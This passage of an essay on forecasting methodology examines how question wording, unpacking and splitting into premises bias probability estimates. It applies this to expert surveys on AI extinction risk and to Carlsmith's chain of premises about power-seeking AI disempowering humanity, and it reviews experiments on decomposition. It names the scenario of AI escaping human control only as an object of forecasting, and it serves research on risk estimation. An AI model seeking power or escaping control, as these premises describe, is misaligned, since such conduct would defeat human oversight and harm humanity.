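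The product of the premises' probabilities can therefore be too low or too high. It is most likely to be too low when there are many premises, each deserves a high probability, and they raise one another's probability more than the author allows for. Leaving out other routes to the same outcome lowers the estimate further. The product is most likely to be too high when several premises deserve low probabilities, or when the author overlooks that success at one step makes a later step harder. The author's choice of which side to describe in detail can also raise or lower it.

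For the estimates in the table, the links between premises and the routes outside the chain seem to matter more than noise. Changing one link doubled the blogger's answer, while removing the noise changed it by a fifth of a percentage point. People can also use evidence to argue about the links and the outside routes, by asking what the world would look like if the earlier premises had come true.

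Comparing a product with a direct estimate doesn't show which is wrong. When the error-free answer is 1%, noise alone makes the average direct estimate nearly six times too high, while a six-step product is about right. When the error-free answer is 50%, the direct estimate is right on average and the product is too low. One would already need a fair idea of the answer to know which case applies to AI.

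## Evidence from surveys and forecasts about AI

Researchers can test whether estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe depend on wording, even though nobody can yet check those estimates against what happens. AI Impacts, a research group, has done this by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen AI researchers. Its surveys are the best evidence so far on whether the answers of people who work on AI depend on how a question describes the future, though they don't include a chain of premises.

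### Losing control of AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues, one in 2022 with 738 participants and one in 2023 with 2,778. In 2023, each participant answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table combines the paper's figures with those in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

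| What the question asked about | People answering | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than AI catastrophe in general. Yet the median probability given for it was twice as high. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, which the forecasters in Istanbul also committed.

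The medians, however, make the difference look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%. Chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten with groups of this size.

The difference between the means is harder to attribute to chance. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which is plausible for answers this skewed, a gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two questions, although only 149 and 162 people answered them. The effect is probably real but much smaller than a doubling.

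It may also result from a misreading. Someone reading quickly could take the second question to ask how likely catastrophe would be if people couldn't control AI. That probability can be higher than the answer to the first question without inconsistency.

The 100-year limit also narrows the event, and it lowered the answers, as it should. The limit rules out some catastrophes without suggesting how one might happen, whereas "inability to control" gives people a mechanism to imagine. This fits the finding that an added detail raises the judged probability mainly when it helps to explain the event.

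Differences in who took part can't easily explain the gaps between the answers to the three questions. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded, but AI Impacts randomly assigned the question versions among those who did, and over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. A skewed sample would mostly shift the answers to all three questions together.

That shift could be large, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly different version of the first question. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience had also chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of typing a number, and answered over two years later. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the people rather than the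 question.

AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that its main result is robust because the median answer was at least 5% for every version of the question. The median was also 5% among people who said they had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that typical AI researchers see a real risk, but weaker evidence for any particular number, since the median can stay at 5% even when the other answers change considerably.

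One such change appears in another question, which nearly all participants answered. It asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the open question about extinction or disempowerment. Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, raise the answer, although this assumption also excludes catastrophes caused by weaker AI.

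Partition dependence predicts a gap in this direction, because the ignorance prior is 20% with five outcomes and 50% for a yes-or-no question. A weight of about 0.24 on the prior and an evidence-based probability of 5.5% would produce both means. This fit is only suggestive, because the two questions differ in other ways and the mean for "extremely bad" was 14% in 2022.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results. A third set of answers to the question about losing control would help show whether its median is higher only because of rounding.

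### Every task and every occupation

The gap is much larger in the researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything. AI Impacts asked some participants when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do this for every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
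|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complicated task. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. For both questions, respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it, so slow employers or protective laws shouldn't affect either date.

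Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest that it may be a framing effect, or that participants may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. They also note that the questions differed in two other ways. Only the tasks question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the occupations question, participants forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

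Thinking through these jobs could have a large effect because, in support theory's terms, it unpacks the ways full automation might not have happened yet, which should make an early date seem less likely. The job people named also limits their next answer. Someone who expects machines to need 80 years to replace scientists can't coherently say that machines will replace everyone in 50. People who answered the tasks question had no such reminder, although a scientist's work also consists of tasks.

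Either date could be the biased one. The list of jobs may have corrected people's neglect of hard cases, or it may have made them dwell on hard cases too much. Grace and colleagues have a third estimate, based on how far each participant thought their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year forecast for tasks than to the 93-year forecast for occupations, but an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

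The assumption about science, the wording and the preceding questions all changed together, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed. AI Impacts could find out by asking some people the occupations question without the specific jobs. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. A single forecast is easier to communicate, but an average of two incompatible answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either.

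The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the participants estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For the tasks question, the chance reached 50% after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also notes that framing effects in expert surveys are substantial.

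### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's premises

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give a probability to each of his six premises. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing estimates from a chain of premises about AI with answers to a direct question.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
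| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes major damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. It disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, not 1%, but each forecaster may still have been consistent. If one forecaster gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each, their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Multiplying the average for each premise gives only 25%. Group figures for the premises may therefore not show that the same people tend to be worried at every step.

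A reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't easily explain why the superforecasters' total is so low. Most of the reduction comes from the 5% they gave the fifth premise, and a pull towards 50% would have raised that number. Removing noise with an error rate of 2% would lower the product of their six probabilities from 0.21% to about 0.13%.

In a separate part of the project, superforecasters directly estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 6%. This is six times the chain's estimate, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The direct question covered catastrophe by 2200 and assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, while the chain covered only catastrophe by 2070 and did not make that assumption.

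The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying the 6% by that gives 2.4%, so more than half of the apparent increase comes from assuming that AGI arrives by then. The extra 130 years could account for the rest, especially since AGI arriving in the 2060s would have little time to cause a catastrophe before the chain's deadline. The direct question also covered catastrophes that don't fit Carlsmith's premises. Someone could coherently give all these answers.

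Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which 88 superforecasters, asked directly, gave a median probability of 0.38% to AI causing human extinction by 2100. Unlike the previous direct estimate, this is lower than the chain's 1%, despite the later deadline, but extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. These comparisons don't show whether splitting the question into premises raised or lowered the superforecasters' estimates.

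### Three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who regularly answer questions about AI. In 2025, it asked them how likely "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress were by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but would rarely solve difficult problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, it would write prize-worthy novels and independently develop cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

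Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that the survey had no option for experts who expected stagnation. Yarrow worried that the three descriptions would anchor people's expectations upwards.

Partition dependence would pull experts' answers toward an even split across the scenarios. With three scenarios, an even split gives each one 33%. Adding a fourth for progress that falls well short of "slow" would give each 25%, so the two lowest would have 50% between them. Suppose the evidence alone would lead an expert to put 30% on progress that is slow or slower, and the expert's answer is an average that gives the even split a weight of 0.3 and the evidence 0.7. The expert would answer 31% with three scenarios and 36% with four. This change is modest, and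 the real one could be smaller because experts know the subject.

One of the report's authors replied on the forum where the criticism appeared, noting that such posts weren't the institute's official position. The author said the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They added that other questions on the panel allowed for very little progress, that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply answers the complaint that pessimists had nowhere to put their probability, but people can understand that a category is broad and still give it too little, as the fault-tree experiments showed.

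A grant-maker who had recommended funding for the institute argued that the answers were evidence against a large wording effect, because the experts would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if it had struck them as a very high bar. Yarrow replied that answers to one version of the question can't show how much the wording matters, because nobody knows how the experts would have answered another. Yarrow is right, since the uneven answers show only that the experts didn't split the total equally.

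The answers are also predicted vote shares rather than probabilities, because the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the wording of its report, and the author agreed to make clear that the scenarios were only the best match. Vote shares, like probabilities, must add up to 100%, so an even split could still influence them, but the figures are poor evidence of how likely the experts think each scenario is.

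### Percentages and "1 in X"

The participants in this dispute also discussed a far larger effect, from a 2023 report by the same institute. When college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When others gave odds in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

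The answer scale and the examples of other risks changed, but the description of the event didn't become more detailed, so this isn't an unpacking effect. A percentage scale makes 1% feel like a very small answer, while the odds of a lightning death draw attention to numbers thousands of times smaller. The comparison can't separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples.

AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny probability. Someone who believed in a risk of 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and those who had thought more about the subject gave similar or higher numbers. These are good reasons not to replace the researchers' 5% with 1 in 15 million, but they don't show how the researchers would have answered on the other scale, which AI Impacts could test directly.

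Anyone comparing a chain with a direct question should use the same scale for both. Otherwise, a difference in how people write small numbers could hide any effect of splitting the question.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to packed or unpacked versions of a chain of premises about AI. AI Impacts randomised the wording of single questions, and Good Judgment used a chain but didn't randomise. An author from the Forecasting Research Institute said the panel would include tests of framing, which may help if they cover such questions.

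A suitable experiment would need at least four groups, all reading the same background material and answering as percentages with the same deadline.

| Group | What people judge |
|---|---|
| A | The catastrophe, in one number, with no premises named |
| B | The catastrophe, in one number, after reading all six premises |
| C | Each premise, assuming that the earlier ones hold |
| D | The failure of each premise, assuming that the earlier ones hold |

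Comparing A with B would show the effect of naming the premises. Comparing B with C would show the effect of judging them separately, and comparing C with D would show whether it matters which side the questions describe. The researchers would multiply the probabilities themselves and hide the running total, so people couldn't adjust their answers to reach a number they already had in mind.

The groups would also have to estimate the same event. Group A's question includes power-seeking catastrophes in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false, so the other groups should give an extra probability for those catastrophes, and the researchers would add it to the total. A fifth group could judge three premises, each made by joining two of the original six. Carlsmith's short version wouldn't work for this because it leaves out the condition about incentives.

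About 170 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 35% in the share who give the catastrophe a probability of 10% or more. Detecting a four-point difference, like the one between AI Impacts' first two questions, would take about 2,500. Afterwards, each person could answer another group's version and explain any disagreement between their two totals. Someone who had forgotten a route to catastrophe would explain it differently from someone who hadn't taken the earlier premises into account.

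## Whether breaking a question into parts makes estimates more accurate

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether a direct estimate or one built from parts is more accurate. Most studies with such questions have been about quantities, such as how much tobacco American farms produce, and only a few have been about probabilities.

### Guessing quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at an American business school up to five questions each. About half the students guessed each answer directly. The others estimated only the parts, which the researchers then combined. One question was about a contest among Philadelphia high schools to send in the most handwritten postcards reading "Carefree Sugarless Gum". Students who estimated the parts gave figures for the population of the Philadelphia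 area, the share of it in high school, the share of those pupils who took part, and the average number of cards each one wrote.

The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the correct answer by the smaller. If the correct answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. The table gives the median ratios for the two groups of students who answered all five questions.

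| Question | Correct answer | First group: direct / split | Second group: direct / split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 2.7 million | 5.4 / 2.3 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | 51 million | 10.2 / 7.0 | 5.1 / 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced in a year | 1.8 billion | 18.0 / 7.4 | 9.0 / 5.7 |
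| Postcards in the contest | 66.5 million | 831 / 148 | 351 / 185 |

Splitting the question almost never made estimates less accurate, and it reduced the error most where students knew least. Even after splitting, though, the typical postcard estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 100. The size of the gain is uncertain, because splitting the tobacco question cut the median error ratio from 103 to 2.1 in a third group, a far bigger improvement than in the other two groups.

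These students used splits that other people had designed. In a side experiment, 11 students who devised their own split did somewhat worse than 11 who were given one, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

### Large numbers and familiar parts

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study in 1988 and also found that splitting questions into parts improved accuracy. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong reexamined the results to see which questions had benefited. On six questions whose answers had more than seven digits and on which people disagreed widely, direct estimates were off by a factor of 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, direct estimates were better, off by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for split estimates.

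They then tried ten new questions on 280 people.

| Question | Correct answer | Average error ratio, direct | Average error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
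| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

For the six large quantities, breaking the question into parts improved accuracy by a median of about fourfold, calculated by dividing the error ratio of the direct estimate by that of the estimate made from parts. MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the improvement as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one error ratio from the other and took the median of the differences. The gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance.

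The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting a question can make estimates less accurate. The split version required an estimate of the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of about two, and their estimates of the parts varied as much as their direct guesses did. Someone guessing directly presumably thinks of a number in the thousands, while someone who multiplies a population in the hundreds of millions by fractions they barely know could get an answer of almost any size.

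MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when the answer is extreme and very uncertain, and when people know the parts better than the whole. They suggest testing a question on about 20 people first, and using the direct guesses if they vary less than the guesses about the parts, or less than the recombined answers. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, similarly reserves the method for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units. It also recommends splitting a question in several ways and combining the results.

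Splitting a question into parts seems to prevent enormous errors more than it produces precise answers. Across the ten questions, 10.9% of direct estimates came within 10% of the correct answer, compared with 9.0% of estimates made by splitting the question. People in both groups had expected at least about a third of their estimates to be that close.

In statistical forecasting too, how much decomposition helps depends on the conditions. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, forecast 12 series of yearly figures, such as airline revenues, by separating the causes that drive them. This more than halved the error for the nine series that fully or partly met the researchers' conditions for using the method, and made little difference for the other three.

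### When errors cancel and when they compound

Splitting a quantity into parts can help because errors in the parts may cancel. Suppose the answer is the product of three parts, and someone's estimate of each is equally likely to be double or half the true value. If the errors are independent, all three are in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the product is then wrong by a factor of 8. The rest of the time, two of the errors cancel and the product is wrong by a factor of 2. Splitting the question this way would therefore help someone whose direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of 10.

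Errors with a common cause don't cancel. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If all three parts in the earlier example are always wrong in the same direction, the product is always wrong by a factor of 8, and a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 5 would be more accurate.

A formula covers the cases in between. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying numbers becomes adding them. If each of n parts has a typical error of σ on that scale, and ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors, then:

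typical error of the product = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With six parts, the error in the product is about 2.4σ if the parts' errors are independent, 4.6σ if their correlation is 0.5, and 6σ if they always move together. Multiplying is worthwhile only if a direct estimate would typically have a larger error.

The same thing happens with probabilities. If the correct probability for each of six premises is 70%, the product is 11.8%. If someone overestimates three of them by a factor of 1.2, at 84%, and underestimates the other three by the same factor, at about 58%, the product is still 11.8%. Overestimating all six by that factor gives a product of 35%, and underestimating all six gives 4%.

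Probabilities can also be split in a way that averages errors instead of multiplying them. Someone who wants the chance of rain tomorrow can first consider whether a storm front will arrive:

P(rain) = P(front) × P(rain given a front) + P(no front) × P(rain given no front)

In 1988, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed how random errors affect this kind of calculation. Suppose the front has a 50% chance of arriving, and rain has an 80% chance with it and a 20% chance without it, so the overall chance of rain is 50%. If a forecaster's two rain figures are each off by 10 points, in random and independent directions, the errors cancel half the time, and the typical error in the answer is about 7 points. Even if both figures are wrong in the same direction, the answer is off by only 10 points.

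The forecaster may also misjudge the chance of the front. A 10-point error there moves the answer by 6 points, because the front changes the chance of rain by 60 points. Including this third error raises the typical error to about 9 points, which removes most of the benefit of splitting the question. A background event with a smaller effect on the chance of rain would add less error.

A chain of premises is a special case of this formula. If the catastrophe can't happen when a premise is false, the second term of the sum is zero. That leaves only a product, with no second estimate whose error could offset the error in the first.

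### Tests with probabilities

The best result for splitting probabilities comes from the averaging kind. In two experiments, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) compared direct answers to 32 general knowledge questions with answers that graduate business students had split using a related event. It measured accuracy with a quadratic score, which penalises a probability by its squared distance from the truth. In a simple version, an estimate of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false.

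The split answers were more accurate, and they changed less when the students took the questionnaire again. The paper attributes the gain to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme probabilities. Splitting an argument into a chain of premises can't be expected to make the final probability less extreme, because multiplying six moderate probabilities produces an extreme one.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, came closer to testing a chain. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound events made up of simpler ones. They calculated a second forecast of each compound event from the probabilities, some of them conditional, that the same person had given for the simpler events. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no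 better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

This is surprising given the marble experiments, in which students judged pairs of draws far less accurately than single draws. Those students knew the single chances quite accurately, though, and the draws were independent, so they didn't have to judge conditional probabilities. People forecasting real events have neither advantage, and errors in their conditional probabilities may cancel out whatever accuracy they gain by multiplying.

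Too few studies have tested decomposition to settle whether it makes estimates more accurate. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post about multiplying probabilities to forecast yes-or-no events, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues. They found that only a few studies had compared split forecasts with those of a control group, and that many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith". They also noted a warning by Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people out. The post's title was originally more critical of decomposition, but its author changed it after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method seemed as weak as the evidence for it.

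The post suggests that four forecasters could run a small trial in under six hours by making 70 forecasts of 20 minutes each and choosing at random whether to split each question. This could detect a large difference between the methods on questions with close to even odds. It would provide very little evidence about rare events, because with 35 forecasts for each method, events with a 5% chance would happen about twice in each group.

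### How long a task will take

People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer than planned. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and *Backward planning* cites evidence of it in personal, academic and office work. In 2004, Kruger and Evans tested a simple remedy by having people list the parts of a task before estimating its length. In one experiment, described by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* summarises Kruger and Evans's work as showing that listing the steps minimises the planning fallacy.

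Later studies mostly agree that listing the parts of a task lengthens time estimates. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, count six papers that found this and two that found no effect. But a longer estimate is more accurate only if the original was too short. Roy and colleagues also describe a 2008 study by Forsyth and Burt, in which adding up estimates for the parts reduced the error when people would otherwise have underestimated the task, but produced too long an estimate when the single estimate was about right.

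*The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation* (Forsyth and Burt, 2006) found that estimating the time for several tasks together can be more accurate than estimating each one separately. In the study, 40 students planned and then carried out six short office jobs, such as proofreading three pages and delivering eight letters. Each student estimated three of the jobs separately and gave a single estimate for the other three combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, partly because people round to the nearest five minutes or so. If someone rounds three three-minute jobs up to five minutes each, the total is 15 minutes, but a single estimate for all nine minutes is likely to be 10.

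Which approach is better seems to depend on the length of the task, and splitting looks most useful for long projects. Forsyth and Burt also examined 35 comparisons of estimated and actual times from earlier research. People had underestimated 11 of the 13 tasks that took a day or more, but only 10 of the 18 that took less than an hour.

Roy and colleagues found that estimates of the parts and the whole can be wrong in opposite directions. In their first study, 381 people heard a song and a news report and filled in a questionnaire, then estimated how long each had taken and how long the whole session had lasted. The estimates for the three parts added up to more than the true length. The median estimate for the whole was too short, at 10.9 minutes for a session that had typically taken 12.1. The two errors were about the same size. People gave all four estimates one after another and still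 didn't make them agree, though they were remembering a session rather than planning one.

Estimates also depend on which parts are named. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked students how long they would need to format a document. The average was 8.5 minutes when no parts were named, 6.2 when the question included quick jobs such as adding italics, and 12.7 when it included inserting phonetic symbols. Nobody formatted the document, so it isn't clear which group was closest. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty is aleatory, meaning it comes from chance rather than missing knowledge.

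### Applying this record to premises about AI

In the planning studies, researchers could time similar tasks and learn that direct estimates were usually too short. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so we can't tell whether a method that lowers direct estimates of the risk would correct an overestimate or worsen an underestimate.

It is also doubtful that people know the parts better than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong test this by comparing how much people disagree about the parts with how much they disagree about the whole. Carlsmith's total and the superforecasters' differ by a factor of five, but their probabilities for his fifth premise, about disempowerment, differ by a factor of eight. Their probabilities for the first, about feasibility, are much closer. This comparison of one author with one group is weak evidence, but it suggests that the chain of premises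 isolates the hardest part of the question without making that part easier to estimate.

Errors in the probabilities assigned to different premises are likely to share causes too. Someone who underrates how well governments respond to accidents will probably assign too high a probability to both the fourth premise, about serious damage, and the fifth. Asking different experts about different premises, an option MacGregor and Armstrong mention for estimating quantities, might make these errors less correlated, but it wouldn't remove an error that the whole field shares.

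The experiments offer little guidance on small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to struggle with very small numbers as well as very large ones, such as the chance of an American dying of botulism in the next year, about 1 in 100 million. But all of their extreme questions had large answers. A quadratic score also changes very little with errors at the low end. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, although the second forecast is five times the first. It would take something like 100 comparable questions to tell which forecast is right, with about one event happening if it's 1% and about five if it's 5%.

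The evidence is more useful for the quantities that some premises depend on. For example, one premise in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is that AI becomes cheap enough to run. This depends on how much computation the work requires, how much a chip can do and what electricity costs. Some of these numbers are large and unfamiliar, and some can be looked up. Splitting the running cost into these parts is much closer to what the experiments tested than multiplying the probabilities of the paper's ten premises.

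## Ways of asking that reduce the effects

Analysts can word their questions to reduce these biases, although Redelmeier and colleagues warn that no simple method eliminates the unpacking effect. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, sort biases by how hard they are to correct. They class the conjunction fallacy as easy to correct, because most people accept that they made a mistake once they see the logic, and an analyst can ask for P(A) and P(B given A) separately. They class the tendency to spread probability equally across the listed options and the effects of splitting or pruning a list as hard to correct, because explanation and training do little to reduce them.

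### Describing the alternatives in equal detail

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A doctor who suspects an ectopic pregnancy should weigh it against appendicitis and other likely illnesses by name, instead of against "something else". They add that unpacking the ways a hypothesis could be false may reduce overconfidence. Someone judging whether an AI system would escape human control could list the main ways people might keep control before assigning a probability.

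They didn't test this advice as a procedure. The nearest test is the experiment with Greg and Lisa, in which naming the rival majors removed about a third of the excess over 100%, so the advice helps but leaves most of the problem.

Unpacking the complement can also make an estimate worse, because it usually lowers the focal probability, which the person may already have underrated. The choice of examples also affects the estimate. Smithson (2022), in *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, describes an experiment in which people estimated how many English words end in "ak". About 78% of the common ones end in "eak", and people who had seen some of those gave larger estimates than people who hadn't. The examples seem to have affected which words people searched for in memory.

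Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest asking experts for extreme or unusual scenarios so that they don't leave something out. This is a good way to compile a list, but naming unusual scenarios in the final question is risky because atypical examples lowered people's judgments in several experiments. An analyst could collect the unusual scenarios first, then name only likely and varied ones in the question, followed by "or in some other way".

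### Choosing the classes

Fox and Clemen recommend using more than one partition, and discussing the classes with the expert before asking for numbers. The weighted-average equation shows what each step can achieve. If p is the probability based on the evidence, n the number of classes and w the weight on the ignorance prior, then:

error in the judged probability = w × (1/n − p)

Suppose p is 20% and w is 0.4. With two classes the judgment is 12 points too high, with four it is 2 points too high, and with ten it is 4 points too low. Asking in several ways shows that the number of classes matters, but averaging the answers removes the error only if some partitions push the judgment up and others push it down. The average for two and four classes is still 7 points too high.

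The error disappears when the classes are equally probable. Discussing the classes first lets the expert redraw them so that they seem about equally likely, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also advise against splits into very unequal parts. Redrawing works for share prices, because an analyst can divide the range of prices anywhere. It is hardly practical for a catastrophe that someone considers 1% likely, since the analyst would need 99 other classes of about the same probability. A long discussion may also inflate the total probability, as Tetlock's scenario exercise did.

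Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also suggest having experts rank the outcomes, then say how many times more likely each is than the next. An expert who considers the first outcome four times as likely as the second, and the second twice as likely as the third, has given odds of 8 to 2 to 1, or 73%, 18% and 9%. The expert never has to divide 100 points among the three outcomes, where it is tempting to give equal shares. But people who are reluctant to give a probability of 0.1% may be just as reluctant to call one outcome a thousand times more likely than another.

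They also recommend asking in levels. If a single list has five kinds of AI catastrophe and "no catastrophe", equal shares give catastrophe 5/6, or 83%. Asking first whether a catastrophe happens, and then which kind, lowers the equal share for catastrophe to 50%, however many kinds there are. That is better, but still a bad starting point for a rare event. People are also pulled toward equal shares within each level. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models this problem in the weights people give to their goals, assuming that they start with equal weights at every branching of a tree and adjust too little.

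Montibeller and von Winterfeldt drew their list partly from experiments and partly from analysts' accounts of good practice, so the remedies don't all have the same support. Clemen (2008) points out in *Improving and Measuring the Effectiveness of Decision Analysis* that validation studies usually test one aspect of a method, such as whether it reduces a particular bias, and don't show whether people who use the method get more of what they want in the long run.

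### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

An analyst who can't prevent a bias may be able to measure it. Suppose someone answers three yes-or-no questions about a share index at the end of the year (the answers are invented):

- it ends below 6,500: 26%
- it ends between 6,500 and 7,000: 32%
- it ends below 7,000: 38%

The first two answers should add up to the third, but their sum is 58%, which is 20 points too high. In the weighted-average model, every yes-or-no answer includes w × 50%. The sum of the first two answers includes this amount twice and the third answer includes it once, so the extra 20 points equal w × 50%, and w is 0.4. Subtracting 20 points from each answer and dividing by 0.6 gives 10%, 20% and 30%, and the first two now add up to the third.

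*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a correction based on the same kind of model and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. Prava and colleagues model each answer an expert gives online or in a workbook as a mixture of what the expert believes, an equal share and two anchors left over from earlier questions. When they applied the model to two sets of answers, the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Careful design didn't remove the anchors, so the researchers also suggest a statistical correction.

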